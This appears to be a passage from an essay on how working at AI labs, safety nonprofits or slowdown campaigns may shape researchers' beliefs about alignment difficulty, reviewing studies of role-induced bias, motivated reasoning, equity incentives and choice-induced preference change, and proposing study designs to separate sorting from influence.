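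Signing was also fairly safe, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. According to a tally that Mowshowitz quoted, 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees had signed by the first evening, or 9.8%, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages are of everyone with a company profile on LinkedIn, including salespeople and lawyers. Most signatories must work outside alignment, since the tally included about 1,100 of them and the 2025 headcount found only 90 technical safety staff at four labs.

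We learn little about an employee's view of alignment from whether she signed, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 30% of a company's staff think alignment is extremely hard, and 12% of them sign, compared with 8% of the rest. About 9% of the company then signs, close to the real figure for Anthropic. Learning that an employee signed raises the chance that she thinks alignment is extremely hard from 30% to 39%, and learning that she didn't lowers it to 29%.

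The difference between companies might be better evidence of sorting. Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, which is what we would expect if worried people refuse to join OpenAI, as Gao says, and choose Anthropic instead. But colleagues and managers may also have made signing more normal at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed. And if sorting explains the difference, people sorted by how much they worry about AI, so Anthropic could have the most worried staff of the three companies and also the most hopeful about alignment.

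## Can a job or an agenda change what a researcher believes?

Sorting could explain all the differences in belief between companies, even if no one's job had changed their mind. But someone who joins a lab may spend years reading what her colleagues read and defending her team's work, and it would be odd if this never affected her view of alignment. The same is true of someone who joins a campaign for a slowdown. It is harder to say how much a job changes people's beliefs, and how.

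### When chance decides the side

Lawyers' predictions about their own cases tend to favor the side they represent. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, noted that this doesn't show that the work biases them, because lawyers choose which side to work for. Alignment researchers choose their employers too, so the most useful experiments are those that assign people to sides at random.

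Spamann ran an experiment in which 391 law students, in groups of three, held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. Two students in each group were opposing lawyers and one was the judge. In an anonymous survey straight afterwards, more than 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, while less than 20% of those who had argued against it did. The share among judges was in between. Most of the students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. In two of the classes, Spamann reminded half of the students that he now wanted their opinion as neutral observers, but this had no detectable effect.

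Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 competitive debaters, who had much more practice at arguing, at four international competitions. The organizers assign sides at random and give debaters 15 minutes to prepare. One motion was to regret the EU's freedom of movement. Before that debate, participants estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the EU's border-free zone. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

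Before the debate began, debaters rated facts that favored their own side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams on their side would win in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. They learned new arguments for the other side during an hour of debate, but the gaps hardly changed (5 and 8 points). The next day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% of its post-debate size. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts, but just as much about which side would win.

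These shifts are modest. If both sides moved equally, each debater moved by about 3.5 points, enough to move a researcher from 50% to 53.5%. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated that their average effect was about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, possibly because journals prefer striking results or laboratory researchers choose divisive topics.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, found a larger effect in one of those laboratory studies, and a way to reduce it. They put 98 business students into pairs and gave each pair the same 27 pages about a road accident. One student sued the other for $100,000, and both were rewarded for accurately predicting what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle out of court. When other students first had to list the weaknesses in their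 own case, the gap was $4,676 and 4% of pairs failed to settle. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias hadn't helped, because they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, a later team that repeated an earlier version of the lawsuit found about half the original effect, which is still large.

Most alignment researchers don't have to argue for a side, so a study of investigators may be a closer parallel. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes a study in which participants investigated a case of cheating at a university, on behalf of either the university or the student. The experimenters told them to be fair and objective, but their judgments still favored the side they were working for. Someone who evaluates her own company's models has much the same instructions.

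Unlike these participants, researchers have thought about their subject for years, so an hour in a role may do little to change their beliefs. But a job lasts much longer than an hour. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the debates reduced disagreement between left-wing and right-wing participants, but not between the assigned sides. They suggested that disagreement persists when people have to keep arguing for their side, which many jobs require every day. Nobody has randomly assigned people to an AI company or a protest group for years, so we don't know whether the effect would keep growing or level off.

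### Searching for evidence and scrutinizing it

The debaters' bias arose partly because they thought of more arguments for their own side than for the other and didn't fully allow for this imbalance. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise traced the bias in their lawsuit experiment to selective evaluation of information.

Seth Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, reviewed research on these biases with alignment in mind. He studied their brain basis before moving into alignment in 2022. By his account, people choosing articles on a disputed question pick almost two that agree with them for every one that disagrees. People who like a conclusion usually rate the evidence for it 8–16% higher than people who dislike it do. They may also remember agreeable evidence about 10% better, though some studies found no difference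 or the reverse. Knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce these biases, because they help people defend a belief as well as correct it.

Herd thinks the biases compound, because what people read limits what they can evaluate, and what they evaluate limits what they can remember. He multiplied his estimates, added guesses about the influence of other people, and made an allowance for biases that pull in different directions. He estimated that if the evidence justifies 50% confidence, a fairly careful scientist would end up at about 70%, and a typical participant in these studies at about 87%. He stressed that the numbers are extremely rough and that some are wild guesses.

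One step in Herd's calculation is doubtful even as a rough estimate. He treats reading almost twice as many agreeable articles as nearly doubling a person's odds, but the effect depends on how many articles she reads and how strong each one is. Suppose each article should multiply Hanna's odds by 1.2 in the direction it argues. If she reads ten and chooses as people do in these studies, about 6.6 will agree with her and 3.4 won't, which takes her from 50% to 64%. After forty articles she would be at 91%. If each article multiplied her odds by only 1.05, ten would take her to 54%. An expert who has read nearly everything doesn't have this problem of selecting what to read, although, as Herd points out, she still chooses which arguments to take seriously.

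Selective scrutiny may matter more for experts. In one study that Herd describes, people with strong political views and a lot of knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly thinking of ways to dismiss them, even though the experimenters had told them to be objective. This isn't always irrational, since a surprising claim deserves a closer look, and Andrew Little has proved that a person with different starting beliefs and no motive can show the same pattern. But some studies suggest that motives matter. In one, by Herd's account, about 15% of people properly looked for evidence against a rule they had no reason to dislike, compared with about 50% when the rule implied that they might die young.

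In a laboratory, this kind of bias would show up as researchers checking unwelcome results more often than welcome ones. If Hanna's tool finds the deception that colleagues planted in a model, she may write up the result the same day. If it finds nothing, she may look for a bug, change a setting and run it again. Each reaction seems reasonable, but together they'll produce too many reported successes. Her team could use its records to count the extra checks that followed each kind of result. A theorist who examines each encouraging experiment for flaws and accepts each discouraging one should do the same count.

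### Colleagues

Hanna gets most of her arguments from the people she works with. In 2023, 80,000 Hours passed on a warning from experts that people at leading labs might change their minds "without ever encountering an argument that you'd currently endorse". For example, a new employee might come to care less about safety purely because her colleagues did. The advice was to keep spending time with people outside the lab who share your values, and to avoid becoming financially or psychologically unable to leave.

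In their updated *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) kept the warning but added that colleagues might also change someone's mind with good arguments. They thought a complete reversal unlikely, because the leading companies seemed at least somewhat concerned about the risks. The warning rests on experts' impressions and general psychology, not on a count of employees whose views had changed. It also applies in both directions, since an unworried engineer who joined a very worried team might become more worried without hearing a good argument for it.

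Deferring to colleagues is often sensible, but it is easy to count the same opinion several times. Suppose Hanna is at 50% on whether interpretability will be enough, and five colleagues tell her over lunch that they think it will. If one such opinion should move her to 80%, then five should make her almost certain, provided each colleague studied the question independently. If four of them got their opinion from the fifth, she should only be at 80%. She can't tell which is the case just from hearing their opinions.

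Researchers can also pick up a way of framing the question from colleagues. Herd compares two well-known accounts of AI risk, by Joe Carlsmith and Nate Soares. Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a disaster and estimated the chance of one at about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Soares listed three conditions that must all hold for things to go well and estimated the chance of disaster at above 90%.

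A person with no strong views could conclude that disaster is unlikely or likely, depending on which list of steps she uses. If she gives each of six steps towards disaster a 60% chance, the chance of disaster is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If she gives each of three conditions for success a 45% chance, the chance of success is 0.45³, or about 9%, which puts disaster at about 91%. Her individual estimates are middling both times, so the list she learned at work may affect her conclusion more than any evidence she saw there. She can guard against this by working through both lists and asking why they disagree.

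### Equity

Employees at frontier labs often receive part of their pay as equity, which rises and falls with the company's value. When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, a critic asked why he was comfortable accepting equity. The critic thought that someone whose job might include evaluating Claude's character should make sure he wouldn't lose huge sums if he concluded that further training was unsafe.

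One Anthropic employee replied that their equity hardly affects their decisions and that directing the money to good causes is worth the conflict of interest. They had legally pledged half of it to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. They couldn't remember ever thinking about their shares when they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. They said that if the shares influenced their decisions, they would have put much more effort into reducing their tax bill. They thought social influences were far stronger, and guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects people's views at least ten times as much.

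Another commenter objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. This was true of the lawsuit participants, who thought only their opponents were biased, and of the shoppers who denied that a stocking's position had affected their choice. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. The point about taxes is better evidence because it concerns what the employee did, but someone who dislikes paperwork might neglect their taxes and still be biased about risk.

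Donating the shares doesn't remove the conflict and may increase the amount at stake. According to another employee, Anthropic gives relatively early staff three dollars for every dollar they donate, on up to half of their equity. Suppose an employee has shares worth $10 million and pledges half. If the company pays its part in shares, charities will get $20 million, and she keeps $5 million. A 20% fall in the share price would then cost her charities $4 million and herself $1 million. Without the pledge, she would have lost $2 million. If she cares about those charities, the pledge gives her more reason to want the company to do well.

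The employee who defended holding equity accepted that pledged money can bias people, but pointed out that colleagues hold far more that will go to similar causes, so an employee who gave up their shares would have almost as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This is a good argument against expecting much from individual sacrifices. But if it is right, the incentive affects everyone at the company who shares these goals, including people who own no shares.

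Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the equity for now, partly to donate and partly for his own freedom and security, and to reconsider as he learned more about his role. He added that a cash salary can have a similar effect, because people may not want to risk losing it by annoying their employer. If only safety staff had to give up equity, their jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, and some good researchers would choose capabilities. Replacing the equity with the same amount in cash would avoid this.

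Anthropic could test how much equity matters by randomly assigning cash or shares to new safety staff who would accept either, then later asking them all to rate the same evidence about the same models. But there are too few such people. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing 20 people with 20 others would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 22 points. Detecting a gap of 3 points, roughly how far each debater shifted, would take about 1,100 people in each group.

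It would be more practical to have the same people rate many test results, some with the company's name and some without. If shareholders were more lenient when they saw their company's name, and colleagues paid in cash weren't, equity would be the likely reason. If both groups were equally more lenient, the cause would more likely be loyalty or familiarity, as the employee suspects. Evaluators might recognize their own model without its name, so the results would need careful editing. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so both sides are guessing about the size of the effect.

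The role experiments support part of the employee's reply. Spamann's students had no financial stake in the case they argued, yet their predictions differed by more than 30 points. So selling their equity wouldn't make a company's staff neutral, although equity could add to whatever bias the role produces.

### Justifying a choice already made

People may also change a belief to make sense of something they have done. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologist Leon Festinger and a colleague had people do a boring task and then tell someone that it was enjoyable. As Schwardmann and colleagues summarize the results, on a scale from −5 to 5, people who received $20 to say this rated the task 0.4 points more interesting than people who received nothing, while those who received $1 rated it 1.8 points more interesting.

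The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to mislead someone, so the well-paid people didn't need to justify it to themselves. If the same holds in alignment, researchers on modest nonprofit salaries may be more inclined than well-paid lab staff to adopt beliefs that justify their work. A lab employee can cite the good pay as a reason for doing the job, but someone who gave up that pay to campaign for a slowdown may find it painful to think that alignment is going well.

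However, this depends on money being an acceptable reason. An employee who cares about AI risk might be embarrassed to say she joined a lab for the salary, and so have more need to believe that her work there reduces the risk. The experiment was also small, with 40 people in each comparison, and it is hard to know how well its result applies to a decision that someone spent months on. Still, it suggests that we shouldn't assume the highest earners are the most biased.

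### Learning from experiments

A job also gives researchers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have. People inside a lab may see stronger models, unpublished failures and the company's actual safety procedures. If this evidence makes Hanna more hopeful, she is learning from it, even though her job caused the change.

How much Hanna can learn this way depends on the question. Herd cites work by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who started from opposing views on expert intuition but agreed that it is reliable only where the world has stable patterns, the expert has had enough practice, and feedback is quick and clear. Hanna has all three when she asks whether a tool will find a planted lie in a familiar kind of model, but none when she asks whether it would work on a system more capable than people, since nobody has one to practice on.

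So Hanna's experience should make her a better judge of her tool than of alignment as a whole. Herd worries that justified confidence about narrow questions spreads to broader ones. Hanna might gradually go from "my tool works on this model" to "we know how to look inside models", and then to "alignment is tractable". Each step seems small, but the last claim depends on much that she hasn't tested. A theorist can make the same mistake by going from a proof that one kind of idealized agent can't be corrected to a belief that no real system can be.

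Listing the weaknesses in one's own case, the remedy that worked in the lawsuit, takes almost no effort. Before a project starts, Hanna could write down the strongest reasons her agenda might fail. Spamann's experience suggests that a general reminder to be neutral wouldn't be enough.

### Do pessimists have reasons to stay gloomy?

The same mechanisms affect people who think alignment is extremely hard. Campaigners may be the group most like the debaters, because their job is to argue repeatedly for one side in public. A company's policy staff have a similar job. An engineer who never has to defend the company's plans may be under less of this pressure than either group. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters scored higher when their beliefs matched their assigned side, so conviction may bring professional rewards.

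Group identity could affect anyone. Herd cites a recent experiment in which experimenters falsely told people that their personality matched some nation's character and put them on a team such as "team France". Even this trivial membership slightly biased their judgments of information. Alignment researchers who have friends, housemates and an online reputation in one camp have much stronger ties. Herd also mentions people's attachment to theories and to a self-image as farsighted or willing to "look doom in the face", and the simpler wish for a bright future.

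MIRI's leaders have faced a more pointed version of the charge. After one critic attacked MIRI's attitude towards other researchers, a reader asked whether the critic meant that Yudkowsky's pessimism was a face-saving strategy his brain had tricked him into, since MIRI's stalled agenda is no disgrace if nobody can solve alignment. The critic replied that this wasn't quite the point, and that the complaint was about MIRI declaring everything doomed without giving people concrete feedback. The critic thought MIRI did this partly because it had believed for so long that only its own approach was serious.

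The reader gave several reasons to doubt the face-saving explanation. Researchers often spend years on work that turns out not to matter, and MIRI deserves some credit for admitting this and moving on. The people who understand a problem best may also be the most pessimistic about it. And everyone's views seem suspiciously flattering to their own work, including the views of people who expect alignment to be easy and would find it inconvenient to be wrong. The critic agreed with the last point but thought it counted more against MIRI, because many researchers who work on current models had changed their minds several times, while MIRI had done so only under great pressure.

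MIRI's leaders thought alignment was hard before their 2017 research program failed, so saving face can't explain their original pessimism. It could explain why they became more pessimistic afterwards, but so could learning from the failure. Someone who learned from the failure should lower her hopes most for approaches that resemble the failed one and only slightly for very different ones, while someone saving face has a reason to lower them for everyone's research. Neutral judges could read research proposals from before and after 2020 and check whether MIRI's criticisms became harsher toward all kinds of approaches. But a general argument that alignment is hard would also lead to harsher criticism, so MIRI could reasonably ask the judges to consider that argument first.

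One participant in the equity discussion accepted that pessimists also need a plan for resisting their friends' opinions, but thought it fair to hold lab staff to a stricter standard because their company might destroy the world. This is a reason to guard more carefully against lab staff's mistakes, but it doesn't make the pessimists' beliefs any more likely to be true.

### Changed beliefs and restricted speech

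Someone can stop criticizing her employer without changing her mind. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. According to 80,000 Hours and Koehler, the agreements also barred signers from revealing that the agreements existed, and OpenAI ended the practice only after a public outcry. Outsiders might have taken former employees' silence to mean that they left on good terms with no serious concerns.

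Current employees may keep quiet even if no agreement requires it, because they want to stay on good terms with colleagues or protect confidential work. If one side keeps quiet more often than the other, outsiders can misjudge what researchers believe. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 alignment researchers think the problem is extremely hard, and 60 don't. If half of the pessimists and a tenth of the others keep quiet, outsiders will hear from 20 pessimists and 54 others. The pessimists' share will seem to be 27% instead of 40%, though no one's beliefs have changed. The opposite distortion can occur at organizations that campaign for a halt, if employees who have grown more hopeful keep quiet for fear of disappointing donors and friends.

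80,000 Hours and Koehler also describe "golden handcuffs", which lead some people to stay at a company after they think they should leave. In that case the job has stopped the person from acting on her belief but hasn't changed it, and perhaps hasn't changed what she tells her friends.

Anonymous surveys can show how much of the difference is in what people say rather than what they believe. If lab staff gave higher estimates of difficulty anonymously than under their own names, while independent researchers gave the same answers both times, the likely reason would be that lab staff are cautious at work. Questions with a correct answer and a prize for accuracy, like those the debaters answered, also give people a reason to report what they really think. Nobody can yet score an estimate of how hard it will be to align a superintelligence, but researchers could ask staff to predict next year's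 results on a specific safety test.

Staying silent may also change what people believe over time. If people at the lab in the example are as guarded with new hires as they are in public, the new hires will think that only about a quarter of their colleagues are pessimists. Some will move towards what seems to be the majority view. Others may have to present the official view to journalists or regulators and may end up partly believing it, like the people who told a stranger that a dull task was fun.

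## Why does a link between jobs and beliefs not show which came first, and what would?

Suppose researchers at frontier labs put the chance that alignment is tractable at 70% on average, and researchers elsewhere put it at 30%. Everyone answers honestly and anonymously, so the gap reflects a real difference in belief. Labs could have produced this gap by hiring only optimists, or by hiring at random and then making their staff more optimistic. A cross-section, which is a survey taken once, can't show which happened because it records only the beliefs people ended up with.

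### Three histories with the same ending

| History | Lab staff, before and now | Everyone else, before and now | Gap before the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sorting | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 40 points |
| Pure influence | 50%, 70% | 50%, 30% | 0 points |
| Half of each | 60%, 70% | 40%, 30% | 20 points |

Under pure sorting, nobody changes their mind. Under pure influence, lab staff start out with the same beliefs as independent researchers and campaigners, but the work each group does then makes lab staff more hopeful and the others gloomier. In the last row, optimists were more likely to join labs, and people's jobs then doubled the gap between the groups.

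A larger cross-section wouldn't help. Even if all of the roughly 600 people in technical safety answered, we would know the size of the gap very precisely but not how it arose.

People who have been at a lab for years may be more hopeful than new hires because the lab influenced them or because less hopeful colleagues left, so comparing the two groups doesn't show which happened. Suppose a lab hires 50 people who put the chance of solving alignment at 80% and 50 who put it at 40%, an average of 60%. If half of the second group leave within three years, the remaining 75 people average 67%. They are then 7 points more hopeful than new hires with the original mix of beliefs, although nobody's belief has changed.

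Telling the histories apart requires measurements of the same people's beliefs from before they took their jobs. Dividing the earlier gap by the present one gives the share of the present gap that sorting explains, which is all of it in the first row, none in the second and half in the third. The earlier gap could also be larger than the present one. If labs had hired people who averaged 80%, and unpublished failures had then lowered their average to 70%, their jobs would have made them less optimistic, but a cross-sectional survey would still show that lab researchers were optimistic.

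Even if researchers at the labs were more optimistic than others before they joined, we wouldn't know why they went there. Their optimism could have led them to the labs, the labs could have selected optimists, or something else could have caused both their optimism and their choice of job.

### When nobody knows the starting belief

A critic without earlier measurements might watch how people react to new evidence instead. But even if lab staff accept every encouraging result and pick holes in every discouraging one, it doesn't follow that they are biased, as Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, proved.

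Researchers who study political bias usually can't observe a motive, so they use party membership as a proxy, much as one might use an employer as a proxy for wanting alignment to be tractable. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, compared a person with a motive to a Bayesian, someone who changes their beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. In his model, every motivated person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", who has no motive but different starting beliefs (priors), and whose beliefs match the motivated person's after any evidence. Herd's *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* summarizes a proof from Little's 2025 article that such an equivalent always exists if a study has only a proxy for people's motives and doesn't know their starting beliefs.

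Suppose the evidence Hanna has seen justifies even odds that alignment is tractable, but her wish for it to be tractable multiplies those odds by four, so she puts the probability at 80%. Nadia, an invented colleague with no such wish, started at 80% because of what she learned as a student. After a disappointing result that is half as likely if alignment is tractable as if it isn't, both drop from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67%. After an encouraging result that is three times as likely if alignment is tractable, both rise to 6:1, or 86%. Hanna's factor of four could just as well have been part of her starting odds, so watching the two respond to new papers, even for years, wouldn't show which one is biased.

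Unequal scrutiny can also be innocent. *Reasoning about climate change* points out that when evidence contradicts something a person has good reason to believe, it can be rational to conclude that the source is unreliable. Suppose a new safety test has a 50% chance of being sound, in which case it is always right, and a 50% chance of being broken, in which case its results are random. The test finds that a training method fails. Someone who was 90% sure the method works should now give the test only a 17% chance of being sound, while someone who was 90% sure it doesn't work should give it 64%. The optimist will therefore look for bugs when the pessimist won't, even if neither has a motive for favoring one result.

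But Little also concluded that we learn almost nothing about a person's motives from the fact that a Bayesian could hold the same beliefs. A lab employee who can derive her optimism from reasonable premises may still be biased, and so may a campaigner who can do the same with his pessimism.

### What breaks the tie

The most direct remedy is to measure people's starting beliefs. Herd describes a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto in which people rated the methods of scientific studies much lower when the results went against their politics and beliefs than when they didn't know the results. Celniker and Ditto had measured prior beliefs separately, so they could tell that preferences had an effect of their own. Accounting for prior beliefs can also remove an apparent bias. In research that *Reasoning about climate change* cites, people who were better at reasoning had seemed more partisan, but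 the link disappeared once the researchers made this correction.

Another remedy is to give people evidence for which the right response is known. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes a version that works whatever people believed at the start. Each participant names a figure they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message, which may be true or false, saying that the real answer is above or below that figure.

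Hanna could do this for the share of planted deceptions that auditors will catch in next year's tests. If she thinks the share is equally likely to be above or below 60%, she should find the messages "more than 60%" and "less than 60%" equally believable. If she puts more trust in the message that supports her agenda, her starting belief can't be the reason. In the original experiment, participants tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

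Real research results seldom come with a known right answer, so Little and Nunnari looked for a test of bias that doesn't need one. They used the fact that a Bayesian who has seen two pieces of evidence should hold the same belief whichever came first, while a biased person might not. If she knows which conclusion she wants before she reads an argument, she can pay less attention to the parts she dislikes, and it is hard for her to recover them later.

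In their first experiment, 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans judged real ballot proposals. Each read a reason for or against the proposal and learned which party's politicians had endorsed it, in random order. The endorsements changed voting intentions more than twice as much as a favorable reason did. But they had no more effect when participants saw them before the reason, so participants may have been trusting their own party's judgment rather than acting out of tribal loyalty.

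The second experiment left the parties out and assigned people at random to argue for or against a proposal. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. When they learned their side first, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari found some evidence that people had paid selective attention to the information, but their memory tests were inconclusive. They suggested that arguing for a position brings out motivated reasoning more than belonging to a group does.

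Varying the order of information would also improve a test of whether evaluators favor their own company's models. An evaluator who sees her company's name might have good reason to be more lenient, because she knows how carefully her colleagues work, so leniency alone wouldn't show bias. If every evaluator learns the name, half of them before reading the results and half afterwards, both groups end up with the same information, and any difference between their ratings is hard to justify.

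This test would miss bias from a motive that only shifts a person's starting belief, as Hanna's does. Such a motive does not affect how she handles later evidence, so it does not show up in the order. Little and Nunnari consider this bias nearly impossible to detect with any design, but they worry about it less because people who differ only in this way will converge as evidence accumulates. This convergence is less reassuring in alignment, where the most informative evidence may come only from systems that are already dangerous.

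### A choice reveals what someone already believed

In a panel survey, we could ask people how tractable alignment is, then ask them again after some have joined labs. This would give us a record of their starting beliefs, but the results could still mislead us, as can those of a similar procedure that psychologists have used to study rationalization since the 1950s.

In some experiments, psychologists ask people to rank a set of items, choose between two they ranked close together, and then rank them all again. The chosen item usually moves up and the rejected one moves down. Psychologists took this "spreading" as evidence that people talk themselves into liking what they chose. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) argues that spreading would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because a ranking measures preferences imperfectly and the choice adds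 information about preferences people already had.

In their example, a child rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, and then chooses the apple over the banana. If she next has to choose between the banana and the cherry, we should expect her to take the banana about a third of the time, rather than half, even if rejecting it had no effect on her. There are six possible orders of preference, and her first choice suggests that hers is one of the three with the apple above the banana: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana or cherry–apple–banana. The banana is above the cherry in only one of these.

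Egan, Santos and Bloom ran this kind of experiment with four-year-olds in 2007. Children who had rejected an item chose it 37% of the time in the next round, compared with 53% for children who had made no first choice. The researchers concluded that rejecting an item made children like it less. Chen and Risen replied that the experiment would produce the same result even if the children's preferences had not changed.

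They then tested their argument on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Everyone also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after both rankings, and their prints still moved apart by 1.75 places. The later choice can't have caused that, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be chance. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. This difference was on the edge of statistical significance, so perhaps half of the first group's 1.94 places came from rationalization.

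Even a careful analyst of alignment careers can make the same mistake. Suppose half of the field believes 60% and the other half 40%, and nobody ever changes their mind. People answer surveys imprecisely, so each answer is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. To compare people with similar beliefs, the analyst selects everyone who answered 50%. Half of them really believe 60% and half 40%. If four fifths of the first half join labs and one fifth of the second half do, the lab group will average 56% in the next survey and the others 44%, so a 12-point gap will seem to have opened after they took their jobs.

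A researcher who matches people on a single answer can mistake errors in their answers for changes in belief. She can avoid this by comparing the average change among everyone who joined a lab with the average change among everyone who didn't. The high and low errors then cancel out, so if nobody's beliefs changed, she finds no change. She could also ask each person several times before anyone chooses a job, because the average of several answers is closer to what the person believes.

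Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is wrong as stated, although it holds in a particular case. They also noted that spreading appears in experiments without the alleged flaw, such as those with blind choices. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014) reached the conclusion in its title. So people probably come to prefer what they chose, but we can't tell by how much from the classic experiments. The same may well be true of researchers and their agendas.

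### Letting chance decide

The best way to find out whether work changes beliefs is to assign the work at random. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a test of motivated reasoning can succeed only if it manipulates people's motives, and he thinks nobody has yet done this cleanly.

Training programs such as MATS could assign some fellows to mentors by lottery, though nobody could assign researchers to AI companies that way. A program could ask each fellow which mentors they would be equally happy with, ask the mentors the same about fellows, and draw lots wherever both sides are indifferent. Among fellows who would be equally happy with either field, some would then work on interpretability and others on agent foundations. Before the draw, at the end of the program and a year later, the organizers would ask all of them how hard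 they think alignment is.

If the two groups' beliefs diverged, sorting couldn't be the reason. The mentors' personalities could be, so each agenda would need several mentors. Some fellows would drop out or switch, and the organizers would have to count them in the group they were randomly assigned to, because otherwise only those content with their agenda would remain. The study would cover only a few months at the start of a career, so we would learn little from it about the effects of ten years at a company with a salary and shares.

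It wouldn't separate learning from self-justification either, since a fellow also learns about interpretability by spending months on it. The organizers could have the groups explain their results to each other for a week. If the fellows' estimates had drifted apart because they had learned different things, this should bring them closer again. The debaters hardly converged after an hour of hearing the other side.

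Random assignment could also help test whether beliefs change agendas. An introductory course could randomly assign students to hear first either a strong case that alignment is tractable or a strong case that it isn't. The teachers would measure how much each student's estimate of tractability changed, then see which jobs and fellowships the students applied for. This comes closest to changing only the belief, although a student might also choose a job because she admired the speaker. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other applied for technical work, a study would need about 93 students in each group to detect the difference reliably.

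### Cut-offs and closures

Some funders score their applicants and fund those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably very similar, so comparing their beliefs two years later is nearly as good as awarding the grants by lottery. The comparison would show whether a grant for an agenda makes people more hopeful about that agenda.

This comparison only works if grantmakers score applicants honestly. If they nudge applicants they like over the line, the two groups will differ from the start. Many rejected applicants will also find money elsewhere. If 40% of them do, and everyone above the line takes the grant, a grant that raises people's estimates by 20 points will produce a gap of only 12. Rejection may also change beliefs, for example if a disappointed applicant decides that the field is hopeless. And the comparison covers only borderline applicants, not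 the strongest ones, whom any funder would support.

Grant proposals are a poor record of applicants' starting beliefs, because applicants know what the funder wants to read. Someone other than the grantmakers should ask applicants about those beliefs and keep the answers from the grantmakers.

When a company closes a team for reasons unrelated to its members' beliefs, they lose their agenda without having changed their minds. If Hanna's lab ended interpretability to save money, she would no longer need to justify the work. If she then became less optimistic about it over the next year while interpretability researchers elsewhere did not, self-justification would be a likely explanation. If her optimism didn't fade, that would count somewhat in favor of learning, though people can also stay loyal to work they have had to give up.

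Team closures are less reliable evidence than cut-offs, because companies rarely close teams at random. Managers may have noticed that the work was failing, in which case the staff are learning the same thing. Former members may also be angry, as some presumably were when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, so it would be better to ask them how well a particular method would do on a particular test than whether they trust the company's approach to safety.

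### Following careers

Researchers would ask the whole field the same questions every three months and compare people who changed jobs with people who didn't. This method doesn't need a lottery or an accident to move people between jobs. The surveys should include people who leave labs and people who join campaigns to slow AI development.

The surveys need to be frequent because beliefs may change shortly before a move. Suppose Hanna gives 50% in January, raises her estimate to 65% after reading a convincing paper in March, applies to a lab in April and starts in June. Surveys in January and July would show that she became 15 points more hopeful around the time she joined, which looks like the lab's influence. A survey in early April, before she applied, would show that the change came first and may have driven her choice.

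Even a panel surveyed frequently leaves several explanations open. A new result might make people more hopeful and also lead labs to hire more of them. People who have grown disillusioned may stop answering. People who join labs may also learn from evidence that only insiders can see. To check this last explanation, the surveys could ask for predictions about tests whose results will come out within a year. If people who joined labs became more hopeful and also started to predict better than those who stayed outside, that would be a good sign that they were learning. If their predictions were no better, their extra hope would need another explanation.

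Written records of beliefs from before the choice are much easier to collect, from old forum posts, course surveys and answers like those Shah gave as a student. They are the best evidence for sorting, but they don't measure influence unless someone asks the same people again. A student who already wants to join a particular lab may have started to think as its staff do, so the best time to ask is before she has any plans. It would also help to record her skills and her supervisor, since either might explain both the belief and the job.

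The beliefs people report after leaving a job are the weakest evidence. If a former employee is more pessimistic about alignment than her old colleagues, the job may have kept her hopeful, she may have left because she was pessimistic, or she may now feel free to say what she thinks. If she is still hopeful, the job may not have affected her beliefs, or its effect may have lasted. Evidence from former employees is more informative if someone recorded their earlier beliefs and if they left for an unrelated reason, such as a partner's job in another country.

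### How many people would it take?

The number of people a study needs depends on how much individuals' beliefs change for reasons unrelated to their jobs. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is large but plausible for guesses about a superintelligence. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about 15.7 × 30² ÷ *d*² people, where *d* is the difference in average change between the groups.

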